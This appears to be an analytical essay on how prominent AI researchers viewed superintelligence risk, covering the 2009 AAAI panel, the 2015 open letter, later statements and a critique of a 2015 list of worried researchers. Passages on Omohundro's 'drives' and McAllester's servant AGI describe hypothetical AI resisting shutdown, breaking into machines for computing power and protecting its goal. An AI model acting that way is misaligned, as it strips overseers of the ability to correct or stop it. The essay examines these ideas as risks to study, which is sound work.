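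Sutton's political views have also become more definite. In Singapore in June 2025, he called AI an "unalloyed good" and said many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He preferred what he calls decentralized cooperation, in which people or machines with different goals work to their mutual benefit. He thought the way to get cooperative AIs was to build a world in which cooperation made sense. A year later, in Beijing, he said he was not afraid of AI and argued against giving a few regulators power over it.

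Much of this clarifies the 2015 talk, but Sutton's view of the danger has changed. In 2015 he warned that AI could turn against masters who enslaved it, and he asked for legal and political mechanisms to prevent trouble. He now warns mainly about frightened people and the authorities they might empower. One can want laws that let humans and AIs live together and still oppose a powerful regulator, but someone has to enforce those laws, and Sutton has not explained who would.

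Sutton is slightly less confident about the near future than he was. 金 (Jin, 2026) reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* that in July 2026 Sutton gave a 10 percent chance of understanding intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. In 2015 he had defined human-level AI in almost the same terms, as understanding intelligence well enough to design our equals, and had given it a 25 percent chance by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040.

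That same month he left Keen Technologies, the game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to start his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He is also involved in a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where robots are meant to learn by trial and error over months. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the aim was to raise the robots like children until they could join and serve human society. Whether they would be slaves under the definition he gave in 2015 depends on whether they want to serve.

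## Supporting safety research while doubting the danger: Eric Horvitz, Yann LeCun and the open letters

Sutton expected people to lose control of AI and thought it was a mistake to try to keep it. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, expected people to stay in control but wanted researchers to study the danger anyway. In 2015, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Yoshua Bengio similarly agreed that the danger was worth studying but thought catastrophe was remote. Reporters could therefore quote them as evidence that experts were calm, and Alexander could quote them as evidence that the skeptics hardly disagreed with the people who were worried.

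### The 2009 panel on long-term AI futures

In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on where AI might lead. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) lists the panel's 25 members, including Dietterich, Etzioni, McAllester and Ng.

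The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) played down the parallel. The biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing".

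One subgroup considered the pace of AI and the loss of control. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The members still thought more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The subgroup also suggested explaining to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely.

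Later writers tended to quote only part of this. Yampolskiy (2021) used the panel as an example in *AI Risk Skepticism* and ended his quotation just before the sentence that calls for research. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the document attached to the 2015 open letter, quotes the call for research and the doubts about an intelligence explosion, but replaces the panel's doubt that people would lose control with an ellipsis.

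The word "overall" also hides individual opinions. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, McAllester chaired the group on long-term control, and a Pittsburgh newspaper reported that he considered self-improving machines inevitable and "incredibly dangerous". Horvitz and Selman gave no count of opinions, so their report doesn't show how many members agreed with McAllester.

About five years later, Selman recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. He thought "a good fraction of AI researchers" had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. More of them now thought human-level AI was approaching, but they had not agreed on what to do about it.

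### Horvitz and Dietterich: a small risk that deserves study

Horvitz went on to set up the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, a program of reports on AI's effects. Horvitz (2014) listed 18 topics in his framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, including privacy, warfare and the loss of control to a superintelligence. He wrote that people's anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He thought research might show that the feared outcome was infeasible or how to make it less likely. On this reasoning, the work is worth doing even if there turns out to be no danger, which is a much weaker motive than Russell's.

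In January 2015 Horvitz discussed the possible loss of control over AI in an online video marking an AAAI prize he had won. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said, and the BBC reported his comments in *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. He explained that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems to use. He was optimistic partly because he expected precautions, so his optimism was not an argument against them.

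Horvitz had told NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify time and effort "even if there was a low, small chance" of such scenarios. That is an argument for doing some research, but not for any particular amount.

In October 2015, Horvitz and Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, set out a joint position in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, an essay in the magazine Communications of the ACM. They wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating the loss of control, even if they considered the risks "very small and far in the future". They put more importance on five nearer problems: software bugs, cyberattacks, instructions that machines take too literally, the handover of control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth.

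They doubted an intelligence explosion because of computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. Suppose a machine has to make n yes-or-no choices and can find the best plan only by checking every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Selman made the same objection in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He said that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood this problem better than newcomers.

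This is a good reply to the claim that doubling a machine's computing power doubles its intelligence, but a weaker one to the possibility of superintelligence, because a machine can be far better than people without finding the best plan. Go has more positions than any computer could check, yet a few months after the essay AlphaGo beat one of the best players in the world by learning which moves to ignore. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves allowed that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

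Their concern about machines taking instructions literally is close to Russell's. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible should not drive at 125 miles an hour. They considered many stories about superintelligence to be variations on this problem. Like Russell, they thought the machine should work out what people intend and ask when it is unsure. But they did not discuss whether a very capable machine might resist correction, which for Russell and Bostrom is what separates superintelligence from a badly programmed car.

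### LeCun: a disaster would take many mistakes

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was the skeptic journalists quoted most. In May 2015, both sides quoted an interview he had given Popular Science that January. Naam's article, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), quotes LeCun's remark that most people who asked what would stop a superintelligence from removing its safeguards were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists. Alexander quoted another answer, in which LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future", people should still think about it, "design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". LeCun suggested AI ethics panels, like the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering was in wide use.

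Each quotation is fair but incomplete on its own. LeCun wanted precautions, by which he meant committees and guidelines at least as much as technical work on controlling a superintelligence.

LeCun was blunter in a February 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He wrote that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and at least a few decades away if it was possible at all. It would take "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design", he wrote, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

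In a question-and-answer session on Quora, LeCun said he differed from the worried researchers over how hard it would be to avoid a catastrophe. City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reports that he did not rule one out, but thought "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He said others believed that we would have to be very smart to prevent it.

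The risk depends heavily on whether a catastrophe requires several mistakes or only one. In an invented example, if engineers must make five independent mistakes to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 10 percent chance, the risk is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If any one of those mistakes is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, even though the engineers are equally competent. LeCun's estimate also depends on the mistakes being independent. If one cause, such as a rush to beat a competitor, makes all five likely at once, the risk is much higher than one in 100,000.

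Muehlhauser replied that he knew of nobody who was worried about the malevolent machine LeCun was arguing against. The concern, he said, was a machine that harms people as a side effect of pursuing something else, and he quoted Russell on the variables that an objective leaves out. On this view, harm doesn't require every mistake on LeCun's list. Nobody has to build in malice or be especially careless, because an objective that seems reasonable could be enough.

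AI Business' *AI Won't Seek to Dominate Humanity Says Facebook's Head of AI* quotes LeCun as saying that it would take time to make AI safe, as it took time to build airplanes that don't crash. He added that the aim was for AI systems to work reliably, and that he did not expect them to take over the world. Engineers made airplanes safe partly by investigating crashes, but nobody could investigate a catastrophe that ended humanity, so the comparison holds only if dangerous AI systems first fail in small ways that society can survive.

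LeCun's view of when human-level AI would arrive stayed the same throughout these years. In April 2017 he said that it was still a long way off and that researchers were "certainly far from superhuman AI", according to Castellanos (2017) in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*.

### Bengio: time to talk, and other things to fear

Bengio's position was close to LeCun's. He discussed it with Knight (2016) in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, published at the end of January. Asked whether AI could start improving itself and become hard to control, he answered, "It's not how AI is built these days." He explained that machine learning systems improved very slowly and in very specialized ways, by going through millions of examples. He said that researchers were still missing something big, because people and animals learn without anyone labeling what they see.

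All of that concerns the methods of 2016, so it is good evidence that no explosion was about to happen but weak evidence about later systems, and Bengio did not claim more. When Knight suggested that the eventual consequences were still important to think about, Bengio agreed: "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." For the foreseeable future, he worried more about misuse, such as military applications, manipulative advertising and the loss of many jobs.

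### What the signers of the 2015 letter asked for

All four men signed the open letter that Russell had drafted. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced it on January 11, 2015, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, when just over 70 people had signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has the full text and gives the number of signatories as more than 8,000.

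The letter is short and mild. The signers noted that AI research was making steady progress and that its benefits could be huge. They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Their strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", or any proposal to slow or stop AI research.

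The institute's list of prominent signers includes Russell, Legg, Hassabis, Horvitz, Dietterich, LeCun, Bengio, Selman and Etzioni. It also includes Geoffrey Hinton, who had pioneered deep learning with LeCun and Bengio, and Peter Norvig of Google, Russell's co-author on the textbook. At least eight members of the 2009 panel are on it, and they could sign without giving up their skepticism. Ng and Brooks are not on the list, but both were busy, so their absence is weak evidence of their views.

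The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when AI Magazine reprinted it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), but not all the signers were AI researchers. The editor noted that signers described themselves as computer scientists, journalists, artists, filmmakers, students and members of many other professions.

People close to the letter disagreed about what it was for. Selman told Popular Science that its purpose was to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to near-term problems. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", and studying it was a job for "a few people". Cecilia Tilli of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote in Slate that she had joined the others in asking for a change in the priorities of AI research. Then Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial,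 and spoke of outcomes from which civilization might not recover. Popular Science added a note admitting it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence.

### The attached research priorities

The attached document brings up superintelligence, but Russell and his co-authors, Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark, began with short-term research. They wanted ways to prove that a system meets its specification, to check that the specification is what people want, to protect the system from attack, and to correct it after it starts running. A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the need to check the specification. If its task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will keep dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

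In the long-term part, Russell and colleagues argue that more research is worthwhile now if there is a "nonnegligible probability" that researchers will build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. They compare this to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down.

The comparison skips a step. A fire is itself the disaster, but the probability in their condition is only the probability of building such a machine. To value the research, one needs two more quantities:

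risk removed = chance of building it × chance of disaster if built × share of that risk the research prevents

If there is a 20 percent chance that superintelligence will be built, and research prevents a tenth of the risk, then someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent would calculate that the research has a 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, chance of preventing it. That is an expected seven million lives saved. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in 100,000 would get one in five million, or 1,400 lives. Both have good reason to pay for a few researchers, and both could have signed the letter, but the first would value the research 5,000 times as highly.

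"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" then described several problems in controlling very capable systems. It called for work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist being switched off or given a different task, and said it might be possible to design a utility function or decision process with this property.

They also wanted to know when a system would try to acquire resources, and suggested, among other things, studying systems that discount the future heavily. Suppose a system can spend one unit of resources now or invest it and have three units in ten years. If it values each year at 99 percent of the year before, the three units are worth about 2.7 to it today, so it invests. At 80 percent, they are worth only about 0.3, so it has no reason to accumulate resources. The drawback is that such a system also gives little weight to harm ten years away.

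Systems that rewrite themselves pose another problem. Gödel proved that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies only on proofs has difficulty establishing that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" leaves open whether anyone can overcome this difficulty. It also suggests research on containers that would limit the damage a badly behaved system could do.

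"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which accompanied the 2015 open letter, proposed studying superintelligence and the intelligence explosion directly, and cited the 2009 panel and Horvitz's memo in support. Citing these skeptics was legitimate because they did favor the research, but it does not show that they favored it for the reasons given in the paper.

### Three statements and the least that each signer accepts

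If people sign only what they believe, a joint letter must be acceptable to its least worried signer. Suppose three researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, 5 percent and one in 100,000. All three can sign "more safety research is worthwhile", but only the first can sign "catastrophe is as likely as not". The organizer therefore has to choose between a long list of names and a strong statement, and readers of the weaker statement cannot tell from a signature how worried the signer is.

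At minimum, signers of the 2015 letter agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was already worthwhile. Someone who considered superintelligence impossible could still sign, because the research also applies to systems like self-driving cars, which have to do what people want.

The Asilomar principles of January 2017 have stronger wording. Attendees at the Beneficial AI conference discussed draft principles, and the organizers kept only the 23 that at least 90 percent of attendees supported. One covers risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Another reads in part, "Superintelligence should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". A third reads, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions" about upper limits on what AI may be able to do.

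Although the principles mention both superintelligence and existential risk, a person can sign them without believing much about either. A signer who expects the risks to have little impact can plan for them with little effort, and a rule about how people should develop superintelligence does not imply that they can. But a skeptic who accepts the principle about upper limits cannot confidently declare superintelligence impossible.

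The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement in May 2023. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. A signer has to accept that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this deserves a great deal of effort. But the statement includes no probability, date or policy and does not mention superintelligence. Someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen could have signed it.

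| | 2015 open letter | Asilomar principles, 2017 | 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Only in the attached document | Named | Not named |
| Extinction or existential risk | Not named | Named, with effort in proportion to expected impact | Named as a global priority |
| Least a signer accepts | Research | Research, and no confident limit on AI's abilities | Danger and priority |
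| Signers include | Russell, Legg, Hassabis, Horvitz, Dietterich, Bengio, LeCun | Russell, Hassabis, Bengio, LeCun | Russell, Legg, Hassabis, Horvitz, Bengio |

LeCun signed the first two texts but not the third. TechSpot reported that he dismissed the fear of extinction that June, and that his advice to anyone who realizes an AI system isn't safe was "just don't build it". Taylor (2023) reported that he also opposed keeping AI research "under lock and key". He still assumed, as he had on Quora, that people would notice the danger in time and stop.

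Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the skeptical 2009 panel, signed the 2023 statement. Bengio, who had changed his mind by then, also signed it.

### Did the two sides really disagree?

After publishing his 2015 list, Alexander argued that there was hardly any controversy. He wrote that the skeptics kept saying that nobody was close to human-level AI or could see a clear path to it, and that demanding a ban on AI research was idiotic. He agreed with both points, and so did the leaders of the movement concerned about AI risk. Both sides also thought that "a couple of bright people" should start on preliminary work, and that nobody should panic. He quoted LeCun and Horvitz and suggested that opponents like them were effectively allies.

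Alexander had good evidence for part of this. LeCun and Horvitz did say what he attributed to them, Selman wanted a few people to work on the problem, and Russell had suggested in 2014 that about a dozen researchers begin with a retreat. Even Popular Science had conceded, in the article Alexander was attacking, that the difference between panic and caution "is a matter of degree".

Both sides recommended putting "a couple of bright people" to work on the problem, but the worried side's proposals went further. Russell wanted to change the goals of the whole field, and MIRI wanted much more of the world's top talent to work on AI safety. Dietterich and Horvitz asked for scholarly work on superintelligence but considered ordinary bugs and cyberattacks more important. Alexander showed that both sides supported research, but they disagreed widely about how dangerous superintelligence was and how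 much priority the research deserved.

He conceded some of this himself. There were "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act", he wrote, and they mostly depended on whether AI might go from human level to far beyond it so suddenly that people could not respond. The connection is simple arithmetic:

latest safe start = arrival of human-level AI + time from there to superintelligence − time needed to solve the safety problem

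LeCun and Bostrom disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. LeCun wrote on Reddit in 2014 that AI would arrive progressively and give people time to decide how to deal with it. This disagreement affects when safety work must begin. Suppose both sides expect human-level AI in 30 years and think the safety problem will take 20 years to solve. If superintelligence comes 15 years after human-level AI, work can wait for 25 years. If it comes within days, work must start within 10 years. If human-level AI might also arrive a decade early, those who expect a sudden jump have to start now.

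Horvitz, Dietterich and Selman had considered an intelligence explosion and thought that computational complexity made it unlikely. Alexander suspected that most AI researchers with opinions did not understand the possibility of a sudden jump, which may have been true of many but was not true of these three. Their argument has the weakness described above, but they disagreed with Bostrom about how intelligence grows, and reading him would not necessarily have changed their minds.

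The agreement about bans did not last. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Russell and Bengio signed, while LeCun and Ng argued against it in a joint discussion, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Russell, Bengio and Hinton signed, and the institute now lists more than 134,000 signatures.

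## The May 2015 list, checked entry by entry

In May 2015 Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft, asked on the blog Marginal Revolution what AI researchers thought of the risks of AI. He noted that Musk, Hawking and Gates had not worked substantially on AI, so he quoted four people who had. Alexander responded later that month with a longer list of names, and argued at the end of it that the two sides hardly disagreed.

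### Naam's four researchers

The four were Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng, all prominent researchers. Only two of their quotations deny that superintelligence is dangerous, though a reader of the list would naturally conclude that the field was unworried. Etzioni called the dystopian vision of AI wrong because it confuses intelligence with autonomy. Littman saw real near-term concerns, such as trading programs that crash the economy or power grids that overreact and shut down, but did not consider computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" a realistic one.

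LeCun said that most people who asked him how to keep a superintelligent AI from removing its safeguards were not AI researchers, but that does not answer their question. Ng said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience or consciousness. That may well have been true, but a machine can be very capable and badly directed without being conscious.

Naam's own argument has the same gap. He wrote that companies have little reason to build a sentient self-driving car, because nobody wants one that asks for a raise or refuses to enter certain neighborhoods. But Russell's argument doesn't assume sentience, only a machine that is extremely good at pursuing the wrong objective. Naam made a more relevant argument elsewhere, but not in this article. He thought that a mind twice as intelligent was probably more than twice as hard to build, in which case self-improvement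 would tend to slow down.

Naam asked a general question and gave four answers from one side. This leaves roughly the impression that all AI researchers were unworried, though he never wrote that. Alexander called the four "cherry-picked" and complained that other articles had already used the same people. That was true of at least two of them, since LeCun had appeared in Popular Science and Ng in Fusion.

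### An entry rule with an "and/or" in it

Alexander published his reply, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on May 22. He set three conditions for inclusion:

1. The person is a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers, or a very well-respected scientist at a big company.
2. The person works in AI and machine learning.
3. The person has made "multiple strong statements" in support of "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

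"Singularity" here means, loosely, the point at which machines outthink people and change becomes too fast to foresee.

The "and/or" admits three kinds of people: those who expect superintelligence in 20 years and fear it, those who expect it in 20 years and welcome it, and those who think it is two centuries away but will probably be a catastrophe. People in the second group do not rebut Popular Science's claim that researchers were not worried. Moravec was included as one of them, and the bookseller's description that Alexander quoted calls his vision "not a bleak" one.

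Alexander had some reason to include enthusiasts. Many people at the time dismissed superintelligence itself as a fantasy that no expert believed in, and a professor who looked forward to it was evidence against that. But Alexander's title was about risk, so a casual reader would assume that everyone on the list was worried.

Alexander then loosened the rule further, explaining that some people on the list had only said the subject was "important and worthy of further study". LeCun and Horvitz, whom he discussed as skeptics, had both said that, so he could have listed them under this looser rule.

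Some entries don't meet the other conditions either. Moravec and Omohundro were former professors who ran their own small organizations, so neither held the kind of post Alexander required. He also quoted only one source each for Moravec, Omohundro, Shanahan, Hutter and Davison, which is not enough to show that they had made multiple strong statements.

### The entries

Alexander listed ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good. The last column of this table covers only the passages he quoted, and several of these people said more elsewhere.

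| Researcher | What Alexander quoted | Date | Claims the quotation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | His website, a comment on Edge, a remark about colleagues | Edge comment: November 2014 | All four |
| David McAllester | A newspaper article, his blog, another person's account of a conversation | 2009 (article and conversation), 2014 (blog) | Possibility, danger, research |
| Hans Moravec | A bookseller's description of *Robot* | Book: 1999 | Possibility |
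| Shane Legg | His doctoral thesis, an interview | Thesis: 2008; interview: probably by 2010 | Possibility, danger, research |
| Steve Omohundro | A paper | 2008 | Danger, research (possibility assumed) |
| Murray Shanahan | A bookseller's description of a forthcoming book | 2015 | Possibility and danger, in the bookseller's words |
| Marcus Hutter | A paper | 2012 | Possibility |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | A book chapter, a Reddit answer | 2012, 2015 | Possibility; finds concern about danger reasonable |
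| Richard Sutton | A talk | January 2015 | Possibility; danger if people enslave AIs; work on institutions |
| Andrew Davison | His website | 2008 to 2012 | Possibility; wants public discussion |
| Alan Turing | A talk | About 1951 | Possibility |
| I. J. Good | A paper | 1965 | Possibility |

Legg's interview is undated, but it probably took place in 2010 or earlier, because he said he expected demand for machine learning to reach the mainstream in the middle of "the next decade", with a boom around 2020.

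Four of the ten living researchers warned of danger in their own words and without conditions: Russell, McAllester, Legg and Omohundro. A generous count reaches seven by adding Schmidhuber, who endorsed Russell's concern; Sutton, whose warning was conditional; and Shanahan, although his bookseller made the claim, not Shanahan himself. In the passages Alexander chose, Moravec, Hutter and Davison expected enormous changes but did not call them dangerous.

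Four of the ten made a quoted statement in 2014 or 2015: Russell, McAllester, Schmidhuber and Sutton. Only Russell and McAllester pass both tests on the strict count. An older statement still has some value, especially if the person kept acting on it. In 2015 Omohundro was running a think tank for making intelligent technology beneficial, and Legg had signed the 2015 open letter. But the dispute was about what researchers thought in 2015, which a 2008 thesis alone cannot establish.

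Turing died in 1954 and Good in 2009, so neither could hold a view in 2015, but their writing shows that the idea is as old as the field. Alexander quoted both a little carelessly. He attributed Turing's remark that we should expect machines "to take control" to a paper called "Can Digital Machines Think?", but it comes from a talk titled "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". In his most famous sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Alexander left out that condition, which is the only part of the sentence about danger.

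Good was also far too optimistic about timing. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", according to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of old forecasts. That gives a range of 1972 to 1989.

Alexander's slips did not all help his case. He made Sutton sound more alarming by dropping the word "all", but he also left out Legg's "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", the most alarming estimate anyone on the list had given.

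### McAllester: conversation first, danger later

McAllester taught at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and his earlier work had influenced Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Alexander used a second-hand account by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, *The Singularity* (2009), which describes a chat Fortnow had with McAllester about the singularity.

According to Fortnow, McAllester expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people can easily converse with computers. People would notice it when automated help systems became helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was the "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. McAllester thought machines could not do everything people do until the chain reaction happened.

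McAllester told Fortnow that the singularity could come within a couple of decades. The estimate he gave the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review later that year sounds more cautious, with a 10 percent chance within 25 years and a 90 percent chance within 75. Fortnow believed that people think in ways computers never can and that there would never be a singularity, so he had little reason to make McAllester's view sound respectable.

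In August 2014 McAllester predicted on his blog that within about a decade computers would be able to hold a compelling conversation over dinner, long before they could program themselves. He was right about the conversation. He considered these early systems safe and wanted to use them to test ways of making AI friendly before "later more dangerous eras". His plan depends on whether methods that work on weak systems also work on strong ones, and the example of factories and forest gives some reason to doubt that they do.

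McAllester confirmed his concern six months after Alexander's list appeared. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker article about Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) quotes McAllester as reluctant to claim 99 percent confidence that nothing will go wrong in the next half century. McAllester said that much certainty felt like hubris. A person could agree with him and still think that we are probably safe.

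Nearly a decade later, in lecture slides titled *AI Safety*, McAllester (2024) distinguished instructions from persistent goals. A chatbot finishes an instruction with a single response and waits for the next one. A persistent goal lasts through many interactions with other people, as when someone negotiates a contract. McAllester thought the leading models of 2024 were safe because they had no persistent goals of their own. That reassurance is out of date, because by 2026 companies were running models as agents that worked toward a goal for hours or days.

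He had expected such agents, arguing that people were bound to build them because a company run by AI would make more money and an army with AI generals would fight better. This is a good reply to Naam, because customers do want a system that keeps working toward their goals without supervision, even if they don't want a car with opinions.

McAllester's remedy was a law restricting AGI to personal servants. Each servant's goal would be to fulfill one person's requests within the law, and that person would be legally responsible for what it did. Society could control all the servants by changing the law. McAllester raised the objection that a servant would seek money, power and its own survival, since these help with almost any goal. He answered that its master wants those things too. But their interests can conflict when the master is considering switching it off. The servant would have to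 obey a request to shut down, but it can fulfill more requests if the master never makes that one, so it has a reason to prevent it.

### Omohundro and Shanahan

Omohundro had been a computer science professor at the University of Illinois, where he worked on machine vision and machine learning. His 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", is a much stronger reason to include him than the passage Alexander took from it.

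The paper opens with a robot that has only one goal, to play good chess. Omohundro argued that without special precautions even this robot would be dangerous:

- It plays no chess while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off.
- More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and use them.
- If somebody changed its goal, it would play less good chess in the future, so it has a reason to protect its goal.

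Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would appear unless designers counteracted them. Russell's premise about survival and resources and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis both build on this work. Omohundro's statement that "all advanced AI systems" are likely to have the drives is too broad, since it does not fit game-playing programs like DQN. But he plainly asserted the danger and wanted a new field of "utility engineering" to deal with it.

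Shanahan's entry rests on much weaker evidence. He was Professor of Cognitive Robotics at Imperial College London, and his book *The Technological Singularity* was due out that August. Alexander quoted Amazon's description of the book, which says that human-level AI is possible but difficult, that the step from there to superintelligence could be very rapid, and that the result is both an existential threat and an existential opportunity. It does not say how likely Shanahan thought the threat was. Publishers also write such descriptions to sell books, which favors phrases like "existential threat" over careful discussion. A reader in May 2015 could conclude from the book that Shanahan took the subject seriously, but little more.

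### Davison's diary

Davison was Shanahan's colleague at Imperial. The Royal Society's *Professor Andrew Davison FREng FRS* credits him with pioneering the use of cameras to let a robot map its surroundings while tracking its own position. From 2008 to January 2012 he kept a sort of public diary, *Singularity Indicators*, about technology that impressed him, such as a highly automated supermarket warehouse and monkeys that moved a robot arm with brain signals.

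Alexander quoted the introduction, in which Davison wrote that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 or 30 years and that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp". Davison also said there that he would mostly stick to facts rather than opinions. His diary entry from July 2011 is better evidence of worry. After seeing a film about Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT critic who attacked Moravec's work, he wrote that he shared many of Weizenbaum's fears about the near future of technology, but doubted that researchers should stop working on potentially dangerous projects. He did not say which fears, so it is unclear whether superintelligence was among them.

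The next entry suggests that Davison's view was not typical of his field. He had given a short presentation on the singularity at a meeting of leading roboticists in Berlin to find out what they thought. He was surprised that the main view was "highly sceptical that we might be close to super-human AI". The roboticists pointed out that robots still struggled to pick up everyday objects and that faster computers would not supply the missing software. Davison suspected that general AI might just be a matter of scale, and that the software might follow fairly easily once the hardware was available. The success of large language models suggests that he was closer to the truth about scale, though handling objects has remained hard.

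The Berlin group was small, and Davison reported only its views on timing, not on danger. But as far as his account shows, nobody was invited for their opinions on superintelligence. In that respect, the group's views are better evidence of what roboticists thought than Davison's own place on the list.

### What ten names can prove

Russell is an expert and his entry is accurate, so the claim that no expert was worried in May 2015 is false, even if the other nine entries were all wrong.

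A list of ten names is almost no evidence of what share of experts are worried. In a field of 2,000 researchers, 100 would be worried if the share were 5 percent, and 1,000 if it were 50 percent. Someone looking for ten would find them either way, so the list gives no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

The searcher's ten names could not narrow down the share of the field that is worried, but a random sample could. Suppose somebody picks 20 of the 2,000 at random, asks all of them, and finds that ten are worried. If half the field is worried, the probability of finding exactly ten is about 18 percent. If 5 percent of the field is worried, it is roughly one in 100 million. The sample all but rules out 5 percent, though the range it leaves is still wide, with the true share probably between about 27 and 73 percent.

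Naam's four unworried experts are no better as evidence. They disprove the claim that every expert was worried, which nobody was making, but they don't show that few or none were. Even if Naam had picked them at random, he would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding four unworried people in a field where half were worried, and about a 41 percent chance in a field where a fifth were.

Searching also tends to turn up people who know one another. Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber had all worked at the same Swiss institute. Davison and Shanahan supervised a student together and went to see a film about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Alexander thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for suggestions, and both organizations were likely to know which researchers shared their concerns. Searching this way was sensible for finding counterexamples but would have been a bad way to estimate what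 share of AI researchers were concerned.

Alexander could have learned more from the same work if he had recorded everyone he looked up. For example, he could have searched for statements by each of the 100 most-cited AI researchers and reported, say, that ten were worried, 15 were unworried and 75 had said nothing. Readers would then have had a rough idea of opinion among those who spoke, and would have known how many had not.

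### How people read and reused the two lists

Two days after Alexander's post, the Future of Life Institute published an article recommending it. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, called the post "a comprehensive review of the opinions of prominent AI researchers". Alexander had chosen people for their opinions, so the post was not a review of opinion among prominent researchers. Krakovna's readers could see this because she reprinted his entry rule in full. She concluded that AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good. Many of them probably did think such research was good, as the signatures on the 2015 open letter suggest, but Alexander's list could not show that the field agreed.

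Some of Alexander's readers went further. One, posting as Planet, wrote that the situation was more or less equivalent to global warming in climatology. Researchers have documented climate scientists' agreement with surveys and literature reviews, but a list of ten names could not show whether AI researchers had reached a similar agreement.

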